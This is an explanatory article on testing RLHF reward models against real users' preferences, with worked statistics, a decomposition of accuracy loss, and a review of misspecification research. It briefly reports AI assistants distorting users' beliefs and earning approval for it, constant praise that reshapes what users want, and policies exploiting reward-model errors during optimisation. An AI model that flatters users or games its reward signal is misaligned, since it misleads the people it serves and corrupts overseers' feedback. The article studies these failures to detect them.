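Users can give a response a thumbs-up before they discover its consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

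In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some people who sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses also did not reliably discourage such behavior. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may really want to defer to an AI. So the ratings don't show that users misjudged their own interests, but they are poor evidence that the conversations were harmless.

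A tester can look for delayed harm by keeping some randomly chosen users on the old policy for months, then asking a random sample of both groups whether they acted on earlier advice and whether they would do so again. Rare problems require large samples. Detecting a rise in a problem's frequency from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1.5 in 1,000 takes about 78,000 independent conversations with each policy. That is feasible for a popular product if software does the first screening, but people should check a sample of the conversations it clears as well as those it flags.

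### Users who differ from annotators

An A/B test includes users unlike the annotators, but the users who leave reactions may not represent the rest. Suppose 2% of users give all the hearts and love a bubbly tone, while most of the others find it irritating. A new policy with a bubblier tone will get more hearts even if most users would prefer the old policy. To detect this, the developer can show a random sample of users two responses to their own prompt and ask which is better. If those users give permission, annotators can judge the same pairs, and comparing the two sets of choices would show whether the annotators were poor substitutes for users.

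The difference can also grow over time. Nie and colleagues tested their reward models on successive batches of annotators' comparisons. A model trained on data up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on the September batch but only 57.2% on the October one. Adding the October data to training raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%. The annotation guidelines had changed little, but the prompts, responses and annotators may have changed, so the drop doesn't show that people's preferences changed.

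### Preferences that the product changes

Using a product can also change what people want from it. Someone who finds constant praise embarrassing in the first week may come to want it after three months. If the reward model predicted from the start that people would prefer praise, its accuracy will rise as users get used to being praised. A tester who looks only at the later choices will wrongly conclude that the model was right from the start.

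To measure this effect, the developer can randomly assign new users to a policy that praises them often or to one that seldom does. After three months, both groups choose between the same pairs of responses, one with praise and one without. If 57% of one group and 50% of the other choose praise, the product has probably changed people's preferences. Detecting a gap that large takes about 800 people per group, each making one choice. The developer should also include people who have stopped using the product, because those who disliked the praise may have left first.

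The usual seven-day test is too short to show whether using the product changes people's preferences. An early gain may also come from novelty, so the tester should check whether it shrinks over the following weeks. If preferences do change, the developer has to decide whether the reward model should match what people wanted before they used the product or what they want afterwards. Choice rates can't answer that question, and the developer needs an answer before calling either prediction correct.

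## Finding which assumption failed and whether it matters

A reward model can fail a test even when the assumption under test is true. Suppose the model predicts that 73% of users will prefer a response, and only 60% do. One score per response may not be enough, but it could also be that users want something different from what annotators wanted, that people didn't read both responses, or that the model had too little training data.

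The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed an undiscovered planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They explained Mercury's odd orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit. Both proposed planets fitted the original observations, so astronomers could only test each explanation by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be. Someone testing a reward model likewise needs a further check for each suspected cause of a failure.

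### A sequence of checks

After reweighting for the mix of prompts, the cheapest check is to have new people relabel some of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the original label. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair. A model that always picks the more popular response will disagree with 30% of the original labels, and a second person will agree with the model on 70% of those pairs. If the model had picked the less popular response, a second person would agree with it only 30% of the time. So if 43% of the second labels match the model's choice, the model picked the more popular response in about a third of the relabeled pairs.

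The tester should leave the original labels out of this count, because those labels are why these pairs were selected. Noise can explain a fall in accuracy only if it has increased. To check this, the tester can collect two new labels per pair on random samples of the old and new data, and compare how often the two labels agree in each sample.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a relabeling check in which three more LLM judges assessed 2,400 responses and the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs from the new verdicts. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in only 1.2%. Reporting the switches separately is useful because a pair that loses its clear winner does less harm in training than one whose preference is reversed. But LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so lawyers might have changed more of the labels.

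The reward model shouldn't decide which labels are noise. In *RLTHF* (2025), flipping every label that a reward model disagreed with changed 25% of the labels in one public dataset and 20% in another. Policies trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The flips may have corrected many mistakes, but they could also have erased minority preferences.

Next, the original annotators and deployment users should choose between the same responses to the same prompts. If their choices are similar, the problem probably lies in the new prompts or responses. If they differ, the two groups may want different things, or the users may know something that the prompt leaves out. To find out which, the tester can give some annotators a short note about the user's situation. If their choices then match the users', the reward model was missing information.

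Missing information can easily be mistaken for a change in people. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict whether someone had a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Much of the drop occurred because people who looked the same in the data had different chances of being employed in the two states. The researchers had deliberately left out education. When they added it, a model trained only on West Virginia data reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

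To find this kind of change, Cai and colleagues compare accuracy only on inputs that are common in both training and deployment. They train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and, when the samples are the same size, weight each example in proportion to its predicted probability of coming from the other source. A training example that looks 80% likely to come from deployment gets a weight proportional to 0.8, and a deployment example with the same probability gets 0.2. If accuracy still differs after this weighting, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. For a reward model, the inputs would be the prompt and both responses.

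The tester then trains a new reward model of the same form on fresh deployment labels and evaluates both models on held-out deployment comparisons. If the new model corrects the error, the old one had extrapolated badly because it had never learned these preferences, though it could have represented them. As a control, the tester trains another model on the same number of extra labels from the original source. If that model improves just as much, the old one had too little data.

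If refitting the same form leaves much of the error, the tester can fit a more flexible model to the same labels. A general preference model relaxes the assumption that preferences come from a single score per response, and a model that also receives information about the user relaxes the assumption that everyone's preferences can be pooled. It is best to relax one assumption at a time, with a model that includes the old form as a special case. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a model that gives each response a distribution of possible scores. If the flexible model removes the error, the assumption it relaxed was probably at fault. If it doesn't, that assumption may still be at fault, because pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of people, as Raheja and Pochhi note.

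If neither model helps, the likely causes are noise, missing information or too little data. Training on different amounts of data can help distinguish them. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, under conditions that include a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and data that cover those features well. If a reward model's accuracy follows a similar curve, four times as many labels halve its shortfall. A model that improves from 60% to 63% when the labels increase from 5,000 to 20,000 would then level off at about 66%. If the label ceiling is 75%, more labels of the same kind won't close the gap between 66% and 75%.

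### Dividing up a 13-point loss

The accuracy of the invented reward model from the section on new prompts fell from 74.4% on annotators' labels to 61% in deployment. The rise in emotional-support prompts from 20% to 60% of the mix explained 7.2 points of the drop, and nearly all of the rest came from an accuracy of 51% on those prompts instead of the expected 60%. In this example, the tester now has larger test sets, with 2,000 held-out comparisons of each kind from the original source and 4,000 from deployment.

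Two new labels on the same emotional-support pair agree 58% of the time in both the old and new data, so label noise has not increased. The original annotators then label 1,000 of the new emotional-support pairs. The old model matches their choices 58% of the time and users' choices 51% of the time, a difference of seven points, give or take four. Most of the unexplained loss in accuracy therefore comes from annotators and users choosing differently, and little of it comes from the new text.

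Refitting a Bradley-Terry model on users' labels raises overall accuracy from 61% to 65%. Giving the model each user's earlier choices raises it to 66.5%, while allowing cycles makes no difference. The loss divides as follows:

| Part of the loss | Points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional-support prompts | 7.2 | ±1.1 |
| Repaired by refitting the same form | 4.0 | ±1.5 |
| Repaired only by adding information about the user | 1.5 | ±1.0 |
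| Not repaired | 0.7 | ±2.1 |
| Total | 13.4 | ±2.1 |

The difference in the third row is probably real but could be as small as half a point, and the one in the fourth could easily be zero. These margins assume independent comparisons and cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test data. Training twice on the same labels can also give slightly different models, so the tester should repeat each refit several times.

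The division also depends on the order of the steps. The 7.2 points come from applying the new mix to the old accuracies. With the new accuracies, 76% on factual questions and 51% on emotional support, the same change of mix lowers accuracy by 0.4 × (76 − 51) = 10 points, which leaves 3.4 for the other causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles several simultaneous changes with Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here that assigns 8.6 points to the mix and 4.8 to the other causes. None of these divisions is wrong, but the tester should choose a method before seeing the results.

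### How much damage a wrong assumption can do

A small error in the assumed link between preferences and choices can change the scores a lot or very little. Suppose 99.9% of people prefer A to B, a score margin of 6.9, but 1% of clicks are slips that record the opposite choice. The observed rate is then 98.9%, and the fitted margin falls to 4.5. If only 60% prefer A, the same slip rate changes the margin by less than 0.01.

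Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this problem for rewards inferred from people's actions, such as how they steer a vehicle. They first prove that when actions are continuous, for any dataset there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. However, in the proof this person deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which real people are unlikely to do.

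They then give conditions that limit the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big]$$

θ* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards. KL is the divergence of the person's real behavior from the assumed model, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. Halving the KL term halves the bound. The bound assumes that a single reward fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

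For a single Bradley-Terry choice, the curvature c is p(1 − p), where p is the choice rate. This is 0.25 for an even split but about 0.01 for a 99% preference, so 2/c rises from 8 to about 200. So the guarantee is weak for lopsided pairs, where the slips did the most damage.

Hong and colleagues also tested simulated people with various biases, and a model of how ten real people played a spacecraft-landing game. The closer the assumed model was to the player's behavior, the more accurate the inferred reward. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, while a reward model for text has far more to learn.

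Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They point out that data rarely determine a single best reward, and that Hong's team left open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they find that very mild errors in the model of a person can cause very large errors in the reward.

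In later work, Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward can rule out such errors in the worst case. For example, choice rates of 50.5% and 49.5% are nearly identical but imply opposite preferences. The proof relies on rewards that leave people almost indifferent, which Skalse and Abate acknowledge may be unlikely. Close calls are common in preference data, but getting one backwards usually does little harm. The damage would be greater if many were misjudged in the same direction and optimization exploited that bias.

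Using the wrong formula can also reverse which type of response scores higher on average. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two responses that agree with the user and two that correct them. The average log-odds favor agreement, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives agreement the lower average score. The example contains a strong cycle, in which one response beats a second 98% of the time, the second beats a third 94% of the time, and the third beats the first 64% of the time. Real preferences may rarely be this extreme.

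### Known and unknown biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tried to infer their rewards from their behavior. Treating these people as rational apart from random noise could be worse than ignoring their behavior. But knowing the type of bias helped, even without knowing its exact strength.

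The same can happen with preference labels. In the earlier example, an impressive phrase in response B gave the better response, A, a fitted margin of −0.5, so the reward model does worse than a coin flip on this pair. If the tester knows only that the phrase adds between 1 and 2 to B's appeal, the corrected margin in favor of A is between 0.5 and 1.5. This estimate is imprecise, but A is ahead across the whole range.

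Chan and colleagues also found that biased behavior can reveal more about preferences than rational behavior. In one example, a rational driver does the same thing whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. An observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell whether they like speed. In the simulations, the observer knew exactly how the bias worked, which a developer rarely does.

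### Wrong assumptions about the available choices

A reward model can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because of its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

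The researchers simulated a person who demonstrates routes across a grid and a robot that infers the reward from them. The median loss of reward was zero in every class of error they tested, because the robot usually behaved equally well despite the error. The worst class had an average loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar classes. In that class, the person couldn't choose the best route and had options the robot didn't know about. The person's choice could then be the worst of the routes the robot thought were available, and the robot would infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

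Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming people had more options. This made the worst errors less likely in their simulations, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot had already assumed too many options.

Annotators see both responses, but users may not look at everything on the screen. Suppose a product always shows a new model's response below the old one, and 40% of users choose the top response without scrolling down. If 73% of those who read both prefer the new response, only 0.6 × 73% = 44% of all users choose it. The reward model then learns that people slightly prefer the old response, even though most users who read both prefer the new one. Randomizing the order would prevent this reversal, and recording whether users scrolled would let the developer exclude choices made without seeing both responses.

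### Measuring the cost in use

A wrong assumption matters only if it leads to worse responses. The developer can test this directly by having the old and repaired reward models each pick the best of the same 16 responses to each prompt, then asking people to compare the picks. Suppose the two models pick the same response on 40% of prompts, and people prefer the repaired model's pick 55% of the time on the rest. The repaired model's pick then wins 53% of comparisons overall, counting identical picks as half a win. The developer can decide whether that improvement is worth the cost of new labels.

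A failed assumption that does little harm in this test may do more in reinforcement learning. Errors on responses the policy seldom writes usually do little harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves this for a simplified policy, but only if those responses are rare enough at the start of training, and the highest starting probability it allows falls exponentially with training time. A developer who plans to train for longer should repeat the test on later versions of the policy.

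### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New labels on the same pairs agree less than before | More noise | Clearer questions, more labels per pair |
| Refitting the same form repairs the error | Bad extrapolation | New labels from deployment |
| Only adding information about users helps | Pooling different people | Scores that depend on the user or group |
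| Only dropping the single score helps | Cycles or other conflicts between pairs | A model that compares responses directly |
| A note about the user's situation changes annotators' choices | Missing information | Add the information to the input, or ask the user |
| Errors grow as optimization gets stronger | Responses unlike the training data | Weaker optimization, then labels on the new responses |
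| Serious errors remain after these repairs | Unknown | Stop using the score in that setting |

New labels aren't always necessary when the inputs have changed. In another of their employment examples, Cai and colleagues trained a model on data in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented. Reweighting the existing data raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting couldn't help, and the researchers needed data on older people to raise accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the invented case, reweighting the old labels towards emotional support might recover some of the 7.2 points, but it would not correct for differences between what users and annotators want.

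Clearer questions can ask annotators for more detail, such as how strongly they prefer one response over another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models that learned from this information were better calibrated and made far fewer errors in which the wrong response won by a large margin. If annotators' standards drift over time, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

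When optimization produces unfamiliar responses, developers can label those responses, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle using a gold reward model instead of people to label responses. Each round gives the policy a new reward model to exploit, so developers should repeat the tests after every round. Where errors are likely to remain, Skalse and Abate suggest conservative optimization methods that allow for errors in the reward.

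A developer can also stop using the score in one setting and keep using it in another. In the invented case, the developer can still use the old model's score to choose between factual answers, but its accuracy on emotional support is close to chance, so there is little reason to use it to choose a reply to someone who is grieving. The developer could start using a repaired score for emotional support once people prefer the responses it ranks highest to randomly chosen ones, with the 95% confidence interval for that preference rate entirely above 50%.
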